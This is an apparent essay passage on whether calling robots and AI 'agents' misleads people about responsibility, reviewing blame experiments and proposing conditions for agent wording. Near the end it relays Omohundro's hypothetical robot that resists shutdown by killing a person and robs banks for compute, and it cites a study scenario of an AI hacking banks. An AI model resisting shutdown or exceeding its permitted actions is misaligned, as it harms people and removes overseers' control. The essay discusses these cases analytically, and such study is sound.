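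There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the story had told some participants that "Jarvis knows this", so they may just have been repeating what they had read. Second, participants found the quotation marks about as suitable for the human employee as for the robot. Anyone who took the marks to mean "not really" should have rejected them for a man who plainly did know, so many participants probably ignored the marks.

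### A robot, an employee and a company do the same harm

The same experiment asked how wrong it was to use the fertiliser and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Stuart and Kneer measure each effect by ηp² (partial eta squared), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for once the others are set aside, and treat values under 0.06 as small. Whether Jarvis was a man, a firm or a robot made no difference to how wrong people thought the action was (ηp² = 0.001) and only a small difference to blame (0.038); people blamed the robot somewhat less. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more (0.219). So people blamed the robot largely on the same grounds as a person, although most philosophers think it makes no sense to blame a robot at all.

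Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody is hurt, people want to find a human who can answer for it and so stop treating the robot as the culprit. If this is right, people are less likely to blame the robot when someone has been hurt, which is when misplaced blame matters most. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), with about 45 people reading each robot version.

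This experiment can't show whether blame moved from people to the machine, because Shill & Co. was left out of the questions. Kneer and Stuart did ask about the company in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. In their story Jarvis is always a robot, and is aware of a 20 per cent chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. The simplest version has concepts such as "potato" and "yield" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated one has those concepts too and forms hypotheses about what people think, and the most sophisticated also has something like emotions. The 347 participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two (ηp² = 0.131), but adding something like emotions made no further difference.

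Kneer and Stuart conclude that people excuse the company to some extent when its robot is more sophisticated. Participants thought it less wrong of the company to let a more sophisticated robot manage the fields (0.071), but the drop in blame was small (0.017) and just short of significance (p = 0.055). Blaming the company less also needn't be a mistake, because a company that leaves its fields to a robot with no concept of pollution has been more careless than one whose robot can take people's health into account. The more careless company deserves more blame, whatever anyone thinks of the robot.

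*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 participants in all, which suggest that blaming a machine does not necessarily reduce the blame people receive. The worry about shifting blame depends on the opposite assumption, that there is a fixed amount of blame to share. In the experiments' scenario, an AI system in a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. The nurse either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board.

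Across the three versions, people shifted responsibility among the humans, but the system's rating stayed effectively the same. The nurse's rating differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, between the versions in which she had some control and the one in which she had none. The ratings for the IT staff and the board differed by more than 0.73 standard deviations. In the second experiment, people blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system's controls were poorly designed, but their blame of the system again did not change.

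People seem to blame a machine more when it carries out the harmful step itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes stories about a human and an AI in which one tells the other to make money, and the other independently decides to hack banks. Participants saw the hacker, whether human or AI, as more of a cause and more to blame. They may still have blamed whoever gave the instruction.

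Stuart and Kneer review other experiments with mixed results. In some, people blame an AI driver more than a human one for the same accident, while in others they find an AI system less at fault than a person. The result may depend on the type of case. In stories based on the trolley problem, for example, people tend to blame machines more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several, but blame humans more than machines for making the sacrifice.

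### Changing only the words

All these stories changed what the machine was or did. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to describe the same event in two ways, and the clearest result from doing so is about a person. As Petersen and Almor recount, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a restaurant fire. Some read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Other researchers got the same result in 2022, when they repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan.

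Crash reports are a closer parallel to the case of robots. BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023) points out that "A pedestrian was hit by a car" leaves out the driver and makes the car the agent. Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes* reports that researchers at Texas A&M and Rutgers gave each of 999 people one of three accounts of such a crash. The account people read affected how they apportioned blame, what punishment they chose for the driver, and which measures they chose to make roads safer.

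But the account that focused on the pedestrian also called the crash an "accident" and mentioned dark clothing, which gives readers a reason to blame the pedestrian however the rest is phrased. It is also unclear whether anyone blamed the car. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Research* says that small wording choices in 200 news articles the team had reviewed earlier consistently shifted blame towards pedestrians and cyclists. So with an ordinary car, leaving out the driver may mainly shift blame to the victim. A driverless car has no driver to mention, and readers might blame the manufacturer or the car itself.

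*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) based its example on a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 after its sellers had said that an artificial intelligence "managed to create art". About 320 people read a story that described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist itself. Those who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and the human artist less responsible, by roughly 0.4. They also held the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible, so describing the AI as an agent shifted some of the artist's responsibility to another person as well as to the machine.

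If the same happened with robots, a manufacturer who called its robot an agent might draw attention to its own engineers and away from the customer who used the robot. But Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories differed in more than wording. The AI artist acted independently and the tool didn't, so readers may have been responding to what the AI artist did.

Petersen and Almor came closer to changing only the words. Their story is about a medical chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people land in hospital and one dies. In one version the chatbot "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company designed the chatbot to give accurate advice, and a recommendation "was generated by" it. The 122 students whose answers counted rated the responsibility of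 the company, the chatbot and the patients on a scale up to 100. Their average ratings were almost the same in both versions:

| Who is responsible? | Chatbot as agent | Chatbot as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The chatbot | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agent wording is dangerous because it leads everyone to hold the company less responsible. They argue that averages represent the ratings poorly, since many students chose 0, 50 or 100, so they use a statistical model that uses only the order of the ratings and accounts for each student's experience with AI. In that model, agent wording raised the chatbot's responsibility ratings among students with little experience (p = 0.032). It also lowered the company's ratings (p = 0.036), especially among students with more experience.

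This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The average for the company went in the opposite direction, and the medians, which don't depend on the shape of the distribution, were 72 and 71. When a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its estimate for wording alone may not describe the average reader. The two versions also weren't quite equivalent, since only the first called the recommendation an error and only the second said that the company had created the chatbot.

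Experience with AI mattered much more than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the chatbot an average of 59.6, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8, a gap of about 26 points. The average scores for the two wordings differed by less than one point. Most of these students were in their first or second year at university and rated their experience as low, so the result is weak evidence about engineers.

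In a dissertation that also uses eye-tracking, Petersen (2025) reports firmer effects. Agent wording made readers hold AI systems more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. It also made sentences easier to process when an AI was the subject of a verb that normally takes a living subject. Petersen thinks the risk is greatest for people who already tend to see machines as human-like, but in the experiment with Almor, a questionnaire about that tendency didn't help predict the ratings.

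Someone who reads "the AI understands" more easily after seeing similar sentences has got used to the phrase, but she may still blame the same people as before. None of these experiments compares "the car hit a cyclist" with "the company's car hit a cyclist". That experiment would be simple to run and more directly relevant to driverless cars than a story about a chatbot.

### Does agent talk make people expect too much?

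Researchers have mostly studied this question by measuring trust. In *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) gave factory workers descriptions of a robot arm that works beside people. In one, "Paul" waited patiently during the lunch break, while in another "UR-5" was switched to idle mode. The human-like description raised trust only among workers who saw the robot as a partner rather than a competitor for their jobs.

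The word "decide" may even put people off. *Linguistic Framing of Artificial Intelligence* reports that both experts and laypeople trusted fictional products more when they were described as supporting people than when they were described as deciding things or being in control. The wording affected trust less than the type of product did, but more than the reader's expertise did. A manufacturer that wants customers to rely on its car might do better to say that the car helps them drive.

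Trust is only an indirect measure of the harm people fear, though. A worker can trust a robot more and still be right about what it can do, and a customer who distrusts a car that "decides" may be overestimating its independence. To show that words make people expect too much, an experiment would have to ask people to predict what a machine will do, such as whether a car will notice a cyclist at night, and then find that the machine falls short. The children who expected a robot to stop playing science games when its playmate cried did expect too much, but the experimenters had told them that the robot was programmed, so the wording is unlikely to have misled them.

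Even without a description, a robot's looks can change how people judge it. In a study that Stuart and Kneer review, Bertram Malle and colleagues told people about a trolley problem faced by a human, a human-like robot, a mechanical-looking robot or an AI in a box. People blamed the human-like robot about as much as the human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the other two machines more. Looking like a person led people to judge the robot more as they would a human, which in this case meant blaming it less.

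How a robot moves also affects what children believe about it. In an experiment that Flanagan and Kushnir describe, five- and seven-year-olds saw a robot dog that moved either by itself or by remote control. They thought the dog that moved by itself was more able to feel upset or get hurt, and that harming it was more wrong.

Outside the laboratory, these influences usually occur together. Epstein and colleagues mention a driving-simulator study that gave people an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a name and a human voice. People trusted the car more when it seemed more human, and how human it seemed also affected whom they blamed for an unavoidable crash. This is some evidence that manufacturers can influence both trust and blame, but the voice may have had more effect than the name.

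### Working with an actual robot

People seem to mind a robot's independence mainly when it leaves them without control. Zafari and Koeszegi (2022), in *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems*, summarise an experiment in which people watched a video of a person and a robot assembling a product, and answered questions as if they were that person. One video showed a fairly predictable robot, and the other showed an unpredictable one, meant to convey a high level of agency. People who attributed more agency to the robot had a more negative attitude to it only if they felt they had little control over the work. The chapter doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. An unpredictable machine is also unpleasant to work with whether or not people regard it as an agent.

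Their second experiment used a real humanoid robot called Pepper, which talked to people while they built a house of cards. It encouraged some of them and told others about the goal and their progress towards it. Those it encouraged felt more confident about working with it. This shows that what a robot says affects the people beside it, but the experiment didn't test whether describing the robot as an agent affects them too.

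A description given in advance can change how we see a person, and it might influence a first meeting with a robot in the same way. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2013) cites a finding that students rated a lecturer as more considerate and more humorous if someone had told them beforehand that the lecturer was warm-hearted rather than cold-hearted. But when Kopp and colleagues tested their wordings again in 2023, with technology students who interacted with the robot, the human-like description no longer made it seem more human. Petersen and Almor report that the students' greater experience with robots may explain this, although the method had also changed. People may also care less about how a robot arm is described once they can watch it work.

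People can also feel differently about their own part in the work. According to *Owning what one did not make*, an earlier study found that people doing a task with a robot felt less that they were acting themselves when they attributed intentional agency to the robot. Asking people about stories set in potato fields can't show this effect, because they are only reading. If the same happens to someone supervising a robot at work, she may be slower to step in when it goes wrong, even if she would say on a questionnaire that she was responsible.

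## When is it acceptable to speak of robots as agents?

In mid-2015 a 22-year-old contractor was setting up a robot at Volkswagen's factory in Baunatal, Germany, when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. Business Insider's headline, *A robot killed a factory worker in Germany*, was typical, and people online soon called the death the first robot homicide. According to VICE's *A Volkswagen Factory Worker Has Been Killed by a Robot*, a company spokesman attributed the death to human error.

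The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley objected to such headlines that July in *Robots can't kill you*, an article in The Conversation. Chrisley grants that in one sense the robot did kill the worker, since hurricanes, cars and guns also kill. But today's robots have no intentions, and "robot kills worker" makes most readers think of murder. Chrisley therefore calls the phrase misleading, "verging on the irresponsible", and prefers "worker killed in robot accident".

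The spokesman also contrasted human error with "a problem with the robot", as if the robot might have been to blame in another case. Chrisley answers that bad programming, a faulty circuit board or a poorly planned installation is also something people got wrong or failed to anticipate. Sometimes nobody is to blame for an industrial accident, but Chrisley thinks the robot never is, at least for now.

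The comparison with hurricanes only partly supports Chrisley. When newspapers report that a hurricane killed forty people, no reader thinks it acted out of malice, so "kill" misleads only readers who already half believe that robots have purposes. A better objection to the headline is that it may draw attention to the robot instead of the separate safety devices around it. In Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to news that factory worker in Germany died*, the engineer Alan Winfield explained that such robots normally work inside a cage, with devices that cut the power when someone opens the door. He guessed that these devices had failed or that somebody had deactivated them.

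### The case for stricter language

Engineers can mislead themselves as well as the public. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. As Melanie Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do rather than what it does. He suggested that programmers call the main loop G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understands something.

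*Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) gives one of McDermott's examples. A program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it now seems to record only that happiness is a G1073.

We can do the same with the car that brakes for a plastic bag, renaming its probability of a pedestrian G0034 and the routine that compares expected losses G0035. G0034 still rises when somebody steps into the road and falls when the road is empty, so an outsider who watched it could work out what it was for. G0035 multiplies two numbers, compares the result with a third and signals the brakes. People will disagree about whether that should be called DECIDE, but their disagreement will at least be about what the routine does.

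Mitchell finds the same habit in how people talk about finished systems. David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo, said that only towards the end of one match had AlphaGo "thought it would win". IBM's website claimed that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Mitchell argues that such remarks, even when meant as shorthand, mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how even experts think. This seems a fairer criticism of IBM than of Silver, because it is hard to say what IBM was reporting, while Silver was reporting that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose late in the game.

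*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) proposes a different metaphor, the robot as a slave, by which Bryson means a servant that people own. Bryson argues that people should answer for what a robot does because they choose its goals, either directly or by choosing how it learns. Bryson welcomes AI that improves human decisions but objects to suggesting that the AI itself makes them. If a tool does damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. Bryson also describes an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning. Then nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. The company has replaced a person, who could have helped, with machines that only do what it chose to pay for.

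Bryson distinguishes an accurate metaphor from an appropriate one, which encourages people to build and sell robots sensibly. "Slave" is not very accurate, because slaves are people who make decisions and sometimes run away, so anyone who took the comparison seriously would credit a robot with more agency than a hammer. Bryson said in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that the chapter's title was a way to get the message across after an earlier paper, "Just an Artifact", had attracted little notice. Bryson still uses the word "agent", calling a robot "an agent, an actor" in the chapter, but opposes treating robots as persons or as able to take the blame. That position is narrower and easier to defend than rejecting the word altogether.

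In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) use the term *sociotechnical blindness* for overlooking the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain a machine. They would call a drone and its software a *computational artefact*, and use "AI system" only for the drone together with those people and the institutions they work for.

They keep the word "autonomous" but use it to mean that conditions during operation determine what the machine does, without a person stepping in. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without anyone's help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. A program that buys shares in the best available company is more autonomous, because what it buys depends on market data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie, the designers can make the program ask its user, take the first alphabetically or pick one at random. The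 version that asks is less autonomous than the others. However, non-experts who hear "autonomous" tend to think of free will and interests of one's own, and conclude that programming won't be enough to control the machine.

Johnson and Verdicchio are less convincing when they argue that people remain in control. They discuss the philosopher Andreas Matthias's example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. Matthias thinks nobody can justly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles, which seems right. But they also say that a robot can do harm only if people have given it the necessary parts and its software contains the instructions, whether a programmer wrote them or the robot learned them. That is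 much less reassuring when the robot can learn the instructions itself. A kitchen robot that can pick up a plate can probably pick up a knife, and it may then do something nobody planned. Its makers are responsible for putting it in a kitchen, but saying "the engineers made it do that" could mislead an inquiry as badly as saying "the robot chose to".

### Fossa's middle position

Fossa thinks it is pointless to try to stop people from describing machines with words for living things. Stories about artificial beings that behave like living ones go back to Homer. Designers build robots to do what previously only organisms did, such as adjusting to their surroundings without supervision, so the machines really do resemble living things. Engineers couldn't have imagined a self-driving car without thinking about human driving. The alternatives are worse, because inverted commas make ordinary speech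 awkward and the formal language of computer science is too technical for most people.

Still, not every such use is good. Fossa distinguishes two ways of understanding the likeness between machines and living things. Someone who treats it as *homology* assumes the machine duplicates the living thing, so the word applies to both without any important difference. Someone who treats it as *analogy* assumes the machine imitates the living thing, and pays attention to the differences as well as the similarities. Using the same word for both encourages homology because the word sounds the same either way, so speakers have to make an effort to keep the differences in mind.

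Fossa wants speakers to make clear what a word highlights, what it hides, how far it applies and what purpose it serves. For example, calling a self-driving car a careful driver highlights that it keeps to the speed limit and stops for pedestrians, but hides that it may not notice its passenger having a heart attack.

Fossa also wants speakers to watch how the new use changes what the word means when applied to humans. People may start to describe human activities by criteria that suit machines, because these are easier to measure, and then assume the new meaning is the scientifically correct one. If "decide" came to mean picking the option with the best score, a magistrate who lies awake over a sentence would seem to be doing only what a computer does faster. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* also raises the worry that people who treat machines as human may end up treating humans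 as machines, but it offers chess as a reassuring example, since nobody thinks a chess program should keep the prize money.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) accept that humanlike terms are often useful to people who build language models. But they argue that the assumptions behind these terms, such as the idea that a model has to reason in natural language, can hold research back.

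If "decide" is a general verb, as Figdor holds, then a car and its passenger might both literally decide, and Fossa has ruled out too much. But Fossa's advice would still be useful, because two things can share an activity without being alike in other ways. A planet and a dancer both rotate, but we shouldn't infer that the planet feels what the dancer feels.

In practice, explaining the differences may not work. At the symposium Facal reports on, Marion Korosec-Serfaty presented research suggesting that making a system transparent and explainable doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing it as humanlike, and sometimes strengthens their impression that it reasons.

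### Five conditions and their problems

Fossa and the stricter writers don't offer a checklist, but their arguments suggest that it is acceptable to describe a robot as an agent when:

- the speaker could restate the phrase in terms of what the machine does
- any conclusions the speaker draws from the phrase are true of the machine
- the responsible people stay in view
- the phrase doesn't mislead its audience
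- no plain term would do as well

McDermott's renaming test and Johnson and Verdicchio's account of autonomy both support asking for a restatement. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) similarly ask researchers who compare artificial and biological intelligence to communicate carefully and consistently.

The objection is that a restatement also lets dishonest speakers deny what they implied. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this *glosslighting*: using a technically redefined word for the sake of its familiar meaning, while being able to deny that meaning if challenged. Their examples include "agentic" software. Google describes AI agents as having "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". According to LaCroix and colleagues, such a system is in practice a loop that generates text,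 calls other programs, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. So a phrase may be seriously misleading even when it can be restated. It would be fairer to ask whether the speaker would mind the audience reading the restatement instead.

Johnson and Verdicchio show why people's inferences matter. They criticise the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagines a chess-playing robot with a drive for self-protection. To keep playing, it kills a person who tries to unplug it, and it robs banks to pay for computing power and chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio say that "self-protection" is a metaphor, and that Omohundro has forgotten the difference between a person's drive and a program's instructions. But Omohundro can make his argument without the metaphor. A robot that is switched off wins no games, so a robot that picks whatever leads to the most wins has a reason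 to prevent people from switching it off, provided it can represent this and act on it. People who disagree about what a machine can do will also disagree about which conclusions are true of it, and checking the wording won't settle their disagreement.

Chrisley, Bryson, and Johnson and Verdicchio all want to keep the responsible people in view. Sanguinetti (2026), in *We're talking about AI all wrong*, likewise asks people to talk less about AI as an autonomous force and more about the people who guide it. But a sentence that names everybody responsible would be hard to read, and naming one engineer before an inquiry ends could be unfair to her. Experiments so far also give only weak evidence that wording alone shifts blame. It therefore makes more sense to apply this condition to a whole document than to each sentence, and mainly to documents that people will use to decide who should pay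 or what to repair.

The condition about audiences has the most support. LaCroix and colleagues point out that until the 1990s humanlike language about AI circulated mostly among experts who knew its limits, but now journalists, officials and customers read it too. They add that inverted commas and footnotes don't excuse a misleading term. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) sets aside the ordinary technical use of "agent" as shorthand for what a program does, and worries about the word only where researchers start to assess an AI system's morals.

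A text can mislead people it was not written for. A journalist may quote a conference paper, and a lawyer may read an engineer's message aloud in court. LaCroix and colleagues hold that people who introduce a misleading term are responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen. That standard is reasonable for a term that a whole industry promotes, but too strict for two mechanics texting each other about a gearbox.

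LaCroix and colleagues ask researchers and journalists to prefer precise, literal terms even if they are less appealing. Conscious Entities agrees that a computer has no idea it is playing chess, but says it would be "tediously pedantic" to deny that it really plays. *AnthroScore* (2024) says that humanlike metaphors for language models encourage misconceptions, but that people often have to give these models humanlike instructions to get the best results.

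Mental words can also make the best warnings. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* explains that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings and can therefore be dangerous. A sign saying "This robot doesn't know you are there" would probably protect visitors better than one about proximity sensors. It seems enough to prefer a plain term when it is about as short and clear as the mental one.

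### An engineer's note and an accident report

Some participants at the symposium suggested that how much humanlike language matters depends on what is at stake in the particular case. In an invented example, a warehouse robot stops if its software estimates at least a 0.05 probability that a person is ahead. An engineer watching it writes to a colleague, "Robot decided aisle 4 was clear and drove on."

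This note is acceptable. Her colleague knows that the probability must have been below 0.05 and that the robot would have stopped if it had been higher. He also knows who chose the figure, because he was in the room. A strict reader might prefer "Robot classed aisle 4 as clear", which is just as short but gives no more information.

The note would be worse if it said that the robot decided the aisle was *safe*. Nothing in the software represents safety. If a loose shelf had been about to fall, the robot would still have driven on. McDermott warned about this kind of mistake, which might lead the engineer to rely on a check that nobody has built. She should write "Person probability below 0.05, so robot drove on."

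Now suppose there was a person in the aisle and the robot broke her leg. An investigator copies "the robot decided aisle 4 was clear" into the accident report. The sentence is as true as before, but the injured woman, her lawyer and the insurer, who are reading the report to find out what went wrong and who could have prevented it, don't know about the 0.05 threshold. They could suppose that the robot looked carefully and made an unlucky mistake. A better version is: "The software put the probability of a person in aisle 4 at 0.02. The warehouse's maintenance team had set the robot to stop at 0.05 or more, so it drove on." The lawyer would then know whom to ask, though the maintenance team may not be at fault, since it may have followed the manufacturer's manual.

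Some accounts of real accidents are much worse. In 1981 Kenji Urada went to inspect a malfunctioning robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries, and it killed him when he got in its way. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who writes that the robot determined "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat" was to push Urada into a neighbouring machine. This wording suggests that the robot recognised a threat and compared ways of removing it.

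That is hard to believe of a factory robot of 1981. In Popular Science's *You Shouldn't Be Afraid Of That Killer Volkswagen Robot*, the law professor Ryan Calo explains that industrial robots tend to repeat the same movements and generally can't tell what they are working with. Unless investigators found evidence of something more, the report should say: "Mr Urada was in the robot's path when its arm moved. The arm pushed him into an adjacent machine." A reader will then ask why the power was on and what should have kept him out of the robot's path. A reader who believed that the robot had removed a threat might instead ask why it thought he was one.

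Calo also quotes titles from the US Department of Labor's log of such deaths, including "Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Robot". These titles mention the robot without suggesting that it reasoned. They leave out the people responsible, which is acceptable in a title if the report includes them.

### A headline, a law and an advertisement

Headlines have even less room for explanation. "A robot killed a factory worker in Germany" is true in the sense that Chrisley allows, and calling it false would be fussy. Its faults, if it has any, are that it makes some readers think of murder and doesn't mention anyone who might be accountable for the death.

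Chrisley's replacement headline, "worker killed in robot accident", avoids implying murder, but "accident" can suggest that nobody was at fault, and prosecutors had opened an investigation into the Baunatal death. A headline such as "Robot crushes worker at Volkswagen plant; prosecutors investigate" avoids implying either that the robot murdered the worker or that the company was blameless. "Robot decided to crush worker" would be indefensible, because nothing in the reports suggests that the robot had compared any alternatives.

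Laws are different because their drafters can define their terms, as treaty drafters can define "select". Sometimes drafters need no agency words. For example, the International Organization for Standardization, as the CDC quotes it, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator" that is programmable in three or more axes. An inspector can check each part of this definition by examining the machine.

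Suppose a city wants to regulate delivery robots and defines an autonomous robot as "a machine that makes its own decisions". A court would have to settle a philosophical dispute before it could say whether the law applied. After a collision, the manufacturer might also cite the definition to argue that the robot had made the decision. Adapting Johnson and Verdicchio's account, the drafters could instead define it as "a machine that moves in response to its sensors without a person approving each movement". This also covers automatic doors, so they would have to add measurable limits, such as weight, speed or place.

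Lawmakers could then keep calling such machines autonomous and state in another clause who pays for damage. But many people will see the label and never read the definition. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, observes that official documents still use phrases such as "trustworthy AI" despite heavy criticism. A city with no established term could choose a duller one, such as "unattended delivery machine".

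An acceptable phrase most easily becomes a bad one in advertisements. For example, a company might sell a care robot with the slogan "It decides when your mother needs help, so you don't have to." An accurate restatement is that the robot phones a relative if its microphone picks up a loud thud, or if nobody has left the bedroom by ten in the morning. An engineer at the company could tell a colleague that the robot "decides when she needs help", and the colleague would know exactly what the engineer meant.

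A customer won't, and she may infer that the robot would notice if her mother seemed confused or stopped eating, and so leave her mother alone for a weekend. The second half of the slogan also encourages the customer to stop checking. If her mother became ill without making a thud, the company could reply that "needs help" in its manual only ever meant a noise or a late morning, which is the retreat that LaCroix and colleagues describe.

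An honest advertisement would say, "The robot phones you if it hears a loud thud, or if your mother isn't up by ten. It misses about one fall in eight, and it can't tell whether she is ill." The figure is invented, but a real company should have one from its tests. The company could still use the word "decides" if it printed these sentences next to it in the same size type. A company that would print "decides" but not these sentences presumably expects customers to overestimate what the robot can do.
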